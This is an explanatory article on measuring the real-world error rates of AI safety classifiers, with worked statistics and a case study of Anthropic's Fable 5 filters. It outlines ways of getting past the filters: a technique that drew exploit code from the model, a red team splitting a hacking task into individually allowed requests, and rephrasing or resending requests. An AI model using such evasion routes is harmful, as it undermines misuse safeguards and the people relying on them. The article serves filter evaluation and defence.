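# How to measure the error rates of AI safety filters after launch

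## What counts as an error by a safety filter, and why are tests before launch not enough?

A safety filter is an automated classifier that runs alongside an AI model and checks users' requests and the model's answers. If it classifies an exchange (one request and its answer) as dangerous, it blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. AI companies use these filters mostly against a few kinds of serious misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The filters make errors both by blocking harmless questions and by letting some harmful ones through.

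Wrong blocks waste the time of people whose work touches a subject the filter guards. Missed harmful requests matter because companies rely on their filters when deciding whether a powerful model can go on general release. Both error rates are hard to measure once a model is in use. Before launch, a company tests the filter on prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless. After launch, users send millions of requests that nobody has sorted, and a few of those users are trying to get past the filter.

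### How a filter works

Much of the public detail about working filters comes from Claude Fable 5, a model unusually skilled in cybersecurity and biology that the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic launched it with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes checks that run on every user request and cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The checks continue while the model writes, so a block can also cut off an answer partway through.

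Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage filter for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a detector that reads the main model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separately trained language model. The outputs of both stages together determine whether the filter blocks. A harmful request that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the second stage, so the whole filter misses at least as many harmful requests as the probe does.

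Flagged requests about offensive hacking currently go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. This rerouting is called fallback. Flagged attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. Fallback makes a wrong flag less harmful because the user still gets a reply, though not from the model they chose.

The main model can also decline a request itself, because it was trained to. Such a refusal appears as ordinary text in the answer, whereas a filter's intervention leaves a technical marker. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, lists a special stop reason, with the somewhat confusing value "refusal", for answers that the classifiers interrupt.

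Tests of the model's own refusals do not measure the filter's behavior. In a comparison Anthropic ran without its production filters, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless but sensitive prompts through the programming interface and 0.59% on the consumer site. Anthropic had launched the same model with almost all biology questions blocked.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Every exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical service might handle 10 million exchanges, of which the filter flags 10,000.

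| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 (true positives) | 8,000 (false positives) | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 (false negatives) | 9,989,500 (true negatives) | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 9,997,500 | 10,000,000 |

Four error rates follow from the table. They differ in which mistake they count and in what they divide it by.

| Rate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
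| False positive rate: share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags | 8,000 / 9,997,500 | about 0.08% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged exchanges that are harmless | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
| False negative rate: share of harmful exchanges that the filter misses | 500 / 2,500 | 20% |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful | 500 / 9,990,000 | about 0.005% |

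Any of these rates can appear as "the error rate" in a press release or a complaint, and all four of the following claims can be true of the same filter. The company can state that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless exchanges. An annoyed customer can answer that four out of five blocks are wrong. A security researcher can point out that a fifth of the harmful exchanges get through, and the company can reply that only about one in 20,000 of the exchanges the filter lets through is harmful.

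Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that the filter judges correctly, is a worse guide than any of the four. This filter is right 99.915% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.975% of the time, because only 2,500 exchanges in 10 million are harmful.

Two other numbers describe the traffic rather than the filter's errors. The prevalence, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The trigger rate, the share of exchanges that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, is 0.1%. Anthropic was giving a trigger rate by session when it wrote that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A company can easily count its flags, but the 500 misses look like ordinary traffic until somebody finds them.

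Careful researchers also confuse these rates. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 44,588 posts by AI agents for private details about the agents' owners. To check the detector, they read 361 posts that it had not flagged and found 6 with real disclosures. They report this as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but it is the false omission rate, because it is the share of unflagged posts that contained disclosures.

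The paper's own counts allow a rough estimate of the false negative rate:

- The detector left 33,480 posts unflagged. At 1.7%, about 560 of them contain a disclosure that it missed.
- The hand checks of flagged posts imply about 7,500 real disclosures among them. The detector therefore missed around 7% of all disclosures.
- The main analysis uses only the flags to which the detector gave high confidence. That discards about 2,000 real disclosures with medium confidence, and the share missed rises to about 32%.

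Luo and colleagues make the same swap with false positives. They found that 45 of 376 high-confidence flags were wrong, and they call this 12.0% a false positive rate. The share of flags that are wrong is the false discovery rate, and the false positive rate is about 2%. These swaps do little to weaken their argument, since they wanted a conservative count of leaks. But a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model would care a great deal whether its filter missed 1.7% of harmful requests or 32%.

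### An error against which policy?

The invented table takes for granted that each exchange simply is harmful or harmless. In a real service somebody has to write down what the filter should stop, and an error exists only relative to that text. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** covers work such as building ransomware, developing malware or sabotaging power and water systems. Anthropic wants the filter to block all of it.
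- **High-risk dual use** covers penetration testing, exploit development and similar tasks that security professionals do every day and criminals do too. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- **Low-risk dual use** covers, for example, scanning public systems, or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
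- **Benign use** covers debugging, patching, log analysis and the like. Anthropic does not intend to block it, though some blocks happen anyway.

Anthropic deliberately sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the filter, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

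Suppose an administrator asks Fable 5 to list the publicly reachable services on her employer's network, and the filter blocks the request. Is that a false positive?

On a policy-based view, the block was not an error, because the filter did what its owner had set it to do. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 uses this view when it describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". On a user-based view, the block was an error, because the user meant no harm and got no help. Anthropic uses this view in its account of the four categories, where it describes false positives as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked" and says that a wider margin produces more of them.

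Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses "false positive" in both senses. It defines false positives as cases where classifiers fire on out-of-scope content, but also applies the term to blocked questions from legitimate biology users, whom the company had knowingly shut out at launch. One such question was "What is protein?", which triggered a downgrade to a weaker model when the newsletter Understanding AI tried it for *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Under a policy of diverting most biology requests, that downgrade was arguably correct.

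The choice changes the false discovery rate a lot. Suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 harmless exchanges that the hypothetical filter flagged were inside the safety margin. The user-based rate calculated from these logs is still 80%, but the policy-based rate is 20%.

The policy-based count separates problems that engineers can fix by retraining the filter from those that only a rule change can fix. But a company can lower this count by writing broader rules. If it declared all of biology off limits, it would have no policy-based false positives in biology, however many students it turned away. The user-based count measures how the filter affects people, but it is harder to apply because the text often doesn't show whether an exchange is harmless. A hired penetration tester and a thief can send the same words, and people who label exchanges disagree about such cases. The four formulas above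 follow the user-based count, so a flagged harmless exchange is a false positive whether or not the company meant to block it. This seems the better default for judging a filter in use, with the policy-based figure reported beside it.

Whether a filter has missed something also depends on how errors are defined. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model on June 12, three days after launch. A policy-based count would include this behaviour as a miss, because Anthropic had set the filter to block it. Anthropic replied that the technique had only produced behaviour within the safety margin and that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean the filter had missed nothing dangerous.

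An auditor who counts errors one exchange at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several exchanges. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten sessions, its testers split a hacking task into small requests that the policy allows individually, and never showed the model the overall goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the missing pieces. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much unaided, so the added danger was probably small. Still, an auditor judging each exchange separately would have marked every unflagged request as correctly passed.

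### Why benchmark results do not carry over

A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, is the usual way to measure a filter before launch. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) merged seven public benchmarks into about 1,400 items, roughly half harmful and half harmless, and tested general-purpose language models and purpose-built filters on them. The harmless items are needed because a filter that flagged everything would look perfect on harmful items alone. Some models came close to flagging everything. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

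Real traffic is nowhere near half harmful, and the false discovery rate depends heavily on prevalence. With π for prevalence, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

False discovery rate = (1 − π) × FPR / [(1 − π) × FPR + π × (1 − FNR)]

The invented filter has a false positive rate of 0.08% and a false negative rate of 20%. On a balanced benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, it would flag 800 of the harmful items and about one of the harmless ones, so its false discovery rate would be about 0.1%. On live traffic, where one exchange in 4,000 is harmful, the same filter with the same error rates has a false discovery rate of 80%.

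If OLMo-2-7B, which flags less readily than the other model, kept its benchmark rates on the invented service, it would flag nearly 980,000 harmless exchanges and catch about 1,150 of the 2,500 harmful ones. Hu weighs the two errors with the formula R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × FNR, where π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The model with the lowest R changes with both π and λ, and it is OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content is harmful. But at the invented prevalence of 0.025%, R is lower with OLMo-2-7B than with no filter only if a miss is more than about 850 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe for rude language.

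Small benchmarks also cannot measure low error rates accurately. The merged set has about 700 harmless items, so a filter with a false positive rate of 0.08% would flag about half an item on average. A test of this size cannot distinguish that filter from one with twice the rate, even though the second filter would wrongly block 8,000 more exchanges out of 10 million.

False positive and false negative rates do not, by definition, depend on how common harmful requests are, but they do change with the content of the requests. XSTest, one of the merged benchmark's seven sources, consists partly of harmless prompts written to provoke needless refusals. Ordinary traffic contains far more requests about things like spreadsheets and recipes, so a false positive rate measured on XSTest probably overstates the rate in use. The merged benchmark is also entirely in English and gives the model one message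 at a time, while real misuse can stretch over a long session with files and tools. The seven sources also define harm differently from one another. ShieldGemma, a filter whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items, but many of the items it missed were outside that policy.

Some filters score well because they are already familiar with the test material. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used filter against manipulated prompts, reached a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught.) On 200 items that the filter had not seen, its F1 was 0.000. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but a difference in the kind of attack between the two sets could also explain it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model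 Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a comparison of ten such filters, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks.

Companies can make tests before launch more realistic by building them from real traffic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the new filter would block. This is better evidence than invented prompts, but the sampled users were working with older models, and people bring different tasks to a more capable one.

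Attackers change their requests in response to the filter, a problem that better sampling does not solve. Before launch, Fable 5.1's filter saturated Anthropic's own test of harmful examples, so the test could no longer reveal weaknesses. The company still wrote that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. It also runs an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls, can detect when the filter blocks it, and can go back and try another route. This is closer to real misuse than a fixed list of examples, but it covers only the strategies that the automated attacker tries.

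Even a carefully tuned system can perform worse when its traffic changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that decide only when they are confident enough, using a public set of requests that included some outside the system's scope. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the data used to set the decision rule. When their share rose to 30%, precision, the share of the system's decisions that were right, fell to 0.753. Adjusting for the new share brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then decided fewer than half of the cases. Performance suffered more when the requests stayed the same but the correct answers changed, much as they do when a company rewrites its policy.

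Anthropic changed its policy, its filter or both several times within three months of Fable 5's launch. When the model returned on July 1 after the export controls, it had a new classifier that Anthropic said blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. An error rate measured in early June therefore described a filter that was no longer in use. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic did not say how much of that came from narrower rules and how much from a better classifier. In September, Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so blocking such a search, which had been correct under the old policy, became an error. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*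 (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

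## What can a company learn from its own logs?

A company can count interventions like those from its logs without anyone judging whether the requests were harmful. Counting them takes little time or effort. The counts show how often the filter acts and, when harmful use is rare, set an upper limit on the share of harmless use it could be blocking. The company can learn almost nothing from them about the harmful use that the filter misses.

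### What the logs hold

A useful log records what the filter did with each exchange and what the user did next. Most of these signals have more than one possible explanation.

| Signal | What it can indicate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Filter score | How close the exchange came to the threshold for a flag | A score is not a probability of harm until somebody checks it against judged examples |
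| Decision | How often the filter acts, on which subjects and how far into an answer | The user may have received some of the text anyway |
| Filter version | Whether a jump in flags follows an update | Platforms may receive the update on different days |
| Product | Where flags concentrate, for example in a coding tool | Products differ in their users as well as their settings |
| Retry | The user thinks the block was wrong | An attacker may be testing whether the filter is consistent |
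| Rephrasing | A harmless user is clarifying | An attacker may be looking for wording that passes |
| Abandoned session | The user gave up | The fallback answer may have been good enough |

Stored scores let engineers calculate how many of last week's exchanges the filter would have flagged at a stricter or looser threshold. This works less well for filters with two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic filter whose probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The other 94.5% have only a probe score, so engineers can't tell from the logs how the slower classifier would have rated them.

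A user may receive part of an answer that the logs record as blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which outsiders attacked an early Anthropic filter. A software fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Anyone counting only flags would have counted those answers as blocked.

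Fable 5's fallback system can raise or lower the number of flags in the logs. Anthropic warns on its help page that if a user switches back to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation, the same filter may act again, so one disputed request can produce two or three flags. If the user stays on the weaker model, as happens by default in the apps, Fable's filter never checks the rest of the conversation. Anthropic also advises users to edit a blocked message before retrying, as an attacker would.

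Retries and rephrasing still help reviewers decide which exchanges to read first. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research by Sharma and colleagues, suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off the filter. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to help find false positives, so reviewers have about a month to read the text behind a suspicious count. But every user signal in the table follows a flag, and someone who gets a harmful answer past the filter has no reason to retry or complain.

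### What the trigger rate reveals about each error

With π again for prevalence, the harmful exchanges that the filter catches make up π × (1 − FNR) of all traffic, and the harmless ones that it flags make up (1 − π) × FPR. Adding the two gives the trigger rate:

Trigger rate = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

In the hypothetical service, the filter correctly flags 0.02% of exchanges as harmful and wrongly flags another 0.08%, so its trigger rate is 0.1%.

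A company can read the trigger rate on the left-hand side from its logs, but it doesn't know any of the three quantities on the right. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the false positive rate can't exceed the trigger rate divided by (1 − π). If the company flags 0.1% of its traffic, that ceiling is 0.10003% at the invented prevalence of one in 4,000, and it would rise only to 0.101% if one exchange in a hundred were harmful. The company therefore knows, without labelling anything, that it wrongly flags at most about one harmless exchange in a thousand.

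The same equation hardly constrains the false negative rate. Here are three filters that would each flag 10,000 of the 10 million invented exchanges:

| Harmful exchanges caught (of 2,500) | Harmless exchanges flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0% | 0.075% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 0.080% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 0.100% |

A filter that catches every harmful exchange and one that catches none can have the same trigger rate. Watching the rate over time helps only a little. If a new attack doubled the share of harmful exchanges that the filter misses, from 20% to 40%, daily flags on a service of this size would fall from 10,000 to 9,500. A school holiday could cause the same drop by reducing the number of biology homework questions. And if the number of attackers doubled, flags would rise by 2,000 even though the filter was no more or less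 accurate.

The upper limit on false positives also applies only to the average over all harmless traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of exchanges and received all the flags, an overall trigger rate of 0.1% would mean that 10% of chemistry exchanges were flagged. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Two production figures and what they measure

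Anthropic's researchers have published two figures for the company's Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic, 0.38% in 2025 and 0.05% in January 2026. Anthropic trains these filters on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 conversations at random from the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. They compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without a filter against chemical weapons. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. They ran the test on sampled conversations, so no user lost an answer because of it.

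Later descriptions of the figure differ. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate of 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it an increase in refusals "on harmless queries". In the original paper, 0.38% is the increase in refusals over the unguarded model. It excludes conversations that the model would have refused by itself, so it isn't the total refusal rate. It also isn't quite the trigger rate, which includes any flags on those conversations. It would be a false positive rate only if all 19 extra refusals were of harmless conversations. That is likely for a random sample, but comparing refusal rates can't establish it.

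Anthropic added that the increase was not statistically significant. It calculated its error bars as if the two refusal rates came from separate samples, although both seem to come from the same conversations. Comparing the systems conversation by conversation would have been a more sensitive test, since a filter can add refusals but rarely removes them. If the filter caused all 19 additional refusals, the 95% interval for its effect is about 0.23% to 0.59%.

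The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They define the figure as the proportion of queries refused, but because the filter wasn't actually refusing queries, it is a trigger rate, the share of queries the filter would have refused. They don't describe any step in which someone judged whether the flagged queries were harmful.

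Anthropic's later summary also presents this figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The figure is a fair upper bound, because harmful queries are rare and the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. But it isn't supported as a measurement of that rate, because the share of flags that were wrong could be anything from none to all.

The same summary reports an 87% drop from the first system to the second, which matches a fall from 0.38 to 0.05. But 0.38 is an increase per conversation for a filter on chemical weapons, while 0.05 is a flag rate per query for a different model and filter. Conversations usually contain several queries, so switching to a per-query rate would by itself lower the number. A better comparison uses the production refusal rate of 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for their version of the older design, which makes the drop about 32%. Two intermediate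 designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's advantages were low cost and resistance to attack.

A low trigger rate partly reflects the threshold engineers chose. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the older design and one of the intermediate ones to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The two systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, so even calibrating on real conversations predicted the live rate poorly.

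The breadth of the policy matters at least as much. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues built for the contest refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Their improved method brought this down to about 1.74% with a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.38% came from the same method with a constitution covering only chemical weapons.

### Exchanges, sessions and users

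Fable 5's launch figure of under 5% of sessions sounds a hundred times worse than 0.05% of queries, but the two could describe equally strict filters. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a flag, and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%.

The rate per session is about 0.5% when a session has 10 exchanges. A rate per session means little unless the company also states how long its sessions are, because a long coding task can easily involve a hundred exchanges.

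Flags aren't independent, either, because a virologist asks about viruses all day, and a flagged file can set off the filter again each time the model reads it. The share of sessions with at least one flag equals the average number of flags per session divided by the average number per flagged session. With 100 exchanges per session and a 0.05% trigger rate, sessions average 0.05 flags. If flagged sessions average ten flags each, only 0.5% of sessions are flagged.

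Anthropic's estimate for another Fable 5 safeguard, which limits the model's help with developing frontier language models, suggests how strong the clustering can be. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the estimate as about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The headline misdescribes the launch figure, which counts sessions with any flag and has nothing to do with greetings. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect around 30% of their traffic. They are probably heavy users, so the true share is likely lower, but it must still be far above 0.03%.

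When flags cluster among a few users, the average can look excellent while those users find the product unusable. A company could easily publish the share of users with at least one flag in a month and the share with more than ten. Clustering also makes the statistics less certain than they look. Ten thousand flags from 200 users are much weaker evidence than ten thousand flags from ten thousand users, so analysts should calculate margins of error by user.

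### The Fable 5 figures, June to November 2026

Anthropic published a series of figures as it changed Fable 5's filters. They count quite different things.

| Date | Change | Published figure | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average | Upper limit on the share of sessions with any flag, all subjects combined |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases | Detection rate for one known technique |
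| August 7 | New biology rules and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests | Change in the number of biology flags |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Change in the average number of flags per session |

Anthropic based its launch figure, just under 5% of sessions, on "early data". Since it published the figure on launch day, the data presumably came from people who had the model before general release, and they may have used it differently from the public. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the filter interrupted at most about 5% of harmless sessions. Anthropic did not give a trigger rate per exchange or say how long the sessions were.

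The June 30 figure covers misses only for a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't estimate the false negative rate over all harmful requests. Anthropic didn't quantify the accompanying increase in false positives. The logs also have a gap because the model was offline for most of the time between June 12 and July 1.

August's 85% is the easiest of the four to mistake for a gain in accuracy. Because Anthropic changed the rules and the classifier together, the figure doesn't show how much either contributed. An invented breakdown shows how a company could separate the two effects. Suppose reviewers take 1,000 biology requests that the old filter flagged, of which the new filter flags 150. They then judge the other 850 under both sets of rules:

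- 600 were forbidden under the old rules and are allowed under the new ones. The policy changed, and both filters were right by the rules of their day.
- 200 were allowed under both. The old filter was wrong and the new one is right, so these are a real gain in accuracy.
- 50 are forbidden under both. The new filter misses them.

The 50 new misses make the headline reduction larger. A full comparison would also cover requests that only the new filter flags. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no rate. The reason for the reduction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the filter has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though it may hardly matter to users, since a student who now gets an answer is better off either way.

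The version field in the logs is also needed to separate the results of different filters. The new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on August 6 and was due to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. A comparison of July with August across all of these platforms would have mixed results from two filters.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This was probably the August reduction, not a second one, because Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same ones deployed with Fable 5. Two successive 85% cuts would have removed almost 98% of the original fallbacks.

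The 60% figure for cybersecurity changed meaning as it spread. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session". ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, and Kelly also uses that description. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop in interventions also came from Fable 5.1's looser policy on vulnerability searches.

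The unit is different again, this time interventions per session. If 5 sessions in 100 go from ten interventions each to four, interventions per session fall by 60%, but the same 5 sessions are still interrupted. The starting point is also uncertain. Kelly gives it as the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If that means the July classifier, part of the improvement only reverses the increase in wrong flags that Anthropic accepted then. The system card does state that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wider safety margin, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

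Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos through recently expanded verification programs. Such programs can lower Fable's trigger rate even if the filter doesn't change, because penetration testers and virologists set off the filter most often, and their flags disappear from Fable's logs when they move to Mythos.

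Anthropic's current help page comes closest to reporting actual error rates. It lists biology, distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor) and frontier model development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no values. According to the same page, a large fraction of dual-use biology queries trigger Fable's fallback, so the ranking probably uses the policy-based count, which excludes intended blocks.

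### Parallel runs, A/B tests and holdouts

Comparing last month's flags with this month's mixes changes in the filter with changes in the traffic. A silent parallel run avoids this by scoring the same exchanges with the old filter and the new one, while only the old one acts. The prevalence is then the same for both, and the trigger-rate equation gives

Fall in trigger rate = (1 − π) × fall in FPR + π × rise in FNR.

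Suppose the old filter flags 0.10% of exchanges and the new one flags 0.06%. If 0.025% of exchanges should be flagged, extra misses can account for at most 0.025 percentage points of the 0.04-point fall, so at least 0.015 points must come from fewer false positives. Reviewers can also compare the filters' accuracy by checking only the exchanges on which they disagree, which are far fewer than all exchanges and include every case where one filter is right and the other is wrong.

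A parallel run has its own limits. When the live filter stops an answer, the new filter has no complete answer to check. Users don't see the new filter's flags, so a conversation that would have ended at the first flag continues and may collect several more. Attackers have also shaped their requests to get past the live filter, so a new one may catch many of those requests in a parallel run and then catch fewer once attackers have had a month to adapt.

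To learn how users react, a company has to let the new filter act on live traffic. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to the old or new filter and compares retries, abandoned sessions and complaints. It should assign whole accounts rather than individual requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker filter. Both filters also have to be safe enough for general use.

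In a randomised holdout, a company lets through a small random share of the cases its filter flags. A payment company can let through a random 1% of the card payments its fraud filter flags and see which ones the cardholders later dispute. This gives it a direct estimate of how many blocked payments were honest. An AI company could reasonably do the same with a filter against rude language.

An AI company could not safely do this with flagged requests for help with biological weapons. Releasing 1% of the flagged exchanges in the invented service would mean answering 100 requests, about 20 of them harmful, and one detailed answer might be enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe. An attacker could also exploit the randomness, since sending the same request 100 times would give a 63% chance of at least one unfiltered answer. If the company assigned the holdout by account instead, the attacker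 would just open more accounts. The company would also learn less than the payment company does, because nobody sends it a dispute notice when a user misuses an answer.

A company can get some of the same information in safer ways. It can limit random releases to requests in the safety margin that reviewers consider plainly low-risk. It can study vetted customers who use the model with fewer filters, as Anthropic's vetted customers do with Mythos, though these customers are far from a random sample and include few attackers. Or it can generate the full answer to a flagged request internally and show it to reviewers instead of the user, although reviewers can't see what the user would have done with the answer.

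## How can a sampling audit estimate errors when harmful use is rare?

To learn what a filter misses, reviewers have to read exchanges it let through. In a sampling audit, they read exchanges drawn at random with known probabilities, so they can estimate error rates for all traffic. This works well for wrong flags, but misses are much harder to measure. In the invented service, only one unflagged exchange in 20,000 is harmful, so reviewers who read a few thousand will probably find none.

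### What a review of the flags can settle

If reviewers label a random 400 of the 10,000 flagged exchanges and judge 320 of them harmless, the false discovery rate is 80%, give or take 4 percentage points. That means about 8,000 flags are wrong. Nearly all of the 10 million exchanges are harmless, so the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, is about 0.08%.

Even if the reviewers read all 10,000 flagged exchanges, they would not know the false negative rate, because any misses are among the 9,990,000 unflagged exchanges that nobody has read. The labels are consistent with any number of misses from 0 to 9,990,000, so the filter could be catching anywhere from 0.02% to 100% of harmful exchanges.

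Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias, which arises when a test result determines whose true condition gets checked. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with a positive scan, the scan will seem to miss hardly anyone, because most of the people it missed never had a biopsy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and shows that it also affects audits of AI output when a model's confidence determines which answers people check.

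The bias can remain even when reviewers read some unflagged traffic. Suppose they label every flagged exchange and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, and find 2,000 harmful exchanges in the first group and 5 in the second. Pooling the labels suggests that the filter caught 2,000 of 2,005 harmful exchanges, or 99.75%. This is too high because each of the 5 sampled misses represents 100 in the full unflagged traffic. The correct estimate is 500 misses, which gives a catch rate of 80%.

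YouTube's blog post *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* states that automated flagging detects 94% of all violating content on the site. However, YouTube's enforcement data sort *removed* videos by who or what detected them first. The 94% probably comes from those data, in which case it leaves out every violating video that nobody found. The same post introduced a measure based on random samples, which avoids this problem.

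### How little an empty sample proves

Suppose the auditors draw 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random and find nothing harmful. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of drawing n of them without a single hit is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 10,000 labels the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 misses in 9,990,000 exchanges. The filter caught 2,000 harmful exchanges, so it could have caught as few as 2,000 out of 5,000, or 40%.

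Finding no misses is also the most likely result. With 500 misses in the traffic, a random sample of 10,000 contains an average of 0.5 misses, and 61% of such samples contain none. A company could run this audit honestly and report no missed harm while its filter let through a fifth of all harmful requests.

| Random unflagged exchanges labelled | Average number of misses found | Chance of finding none | Most misses compatible with finding none | Lowest share of harm caught |
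|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 30,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 3,000 | 40% |
| 60,000 | 3 | 5% | 500 | 80% |

One hit doesn't help much. It raises the estimate from zero to about 1,000 misses and the upper limit to about 4,700.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of hits. With k hits, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate. Estimating the number of misses to within 50% takes about 15 hits, and so around 300,000 labels. To get within 20%, the auditors would need 96 hits, which means labeling 1.9 million exchanges, almost a fifth of all traffic.

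### Sorting exchanges by filter score

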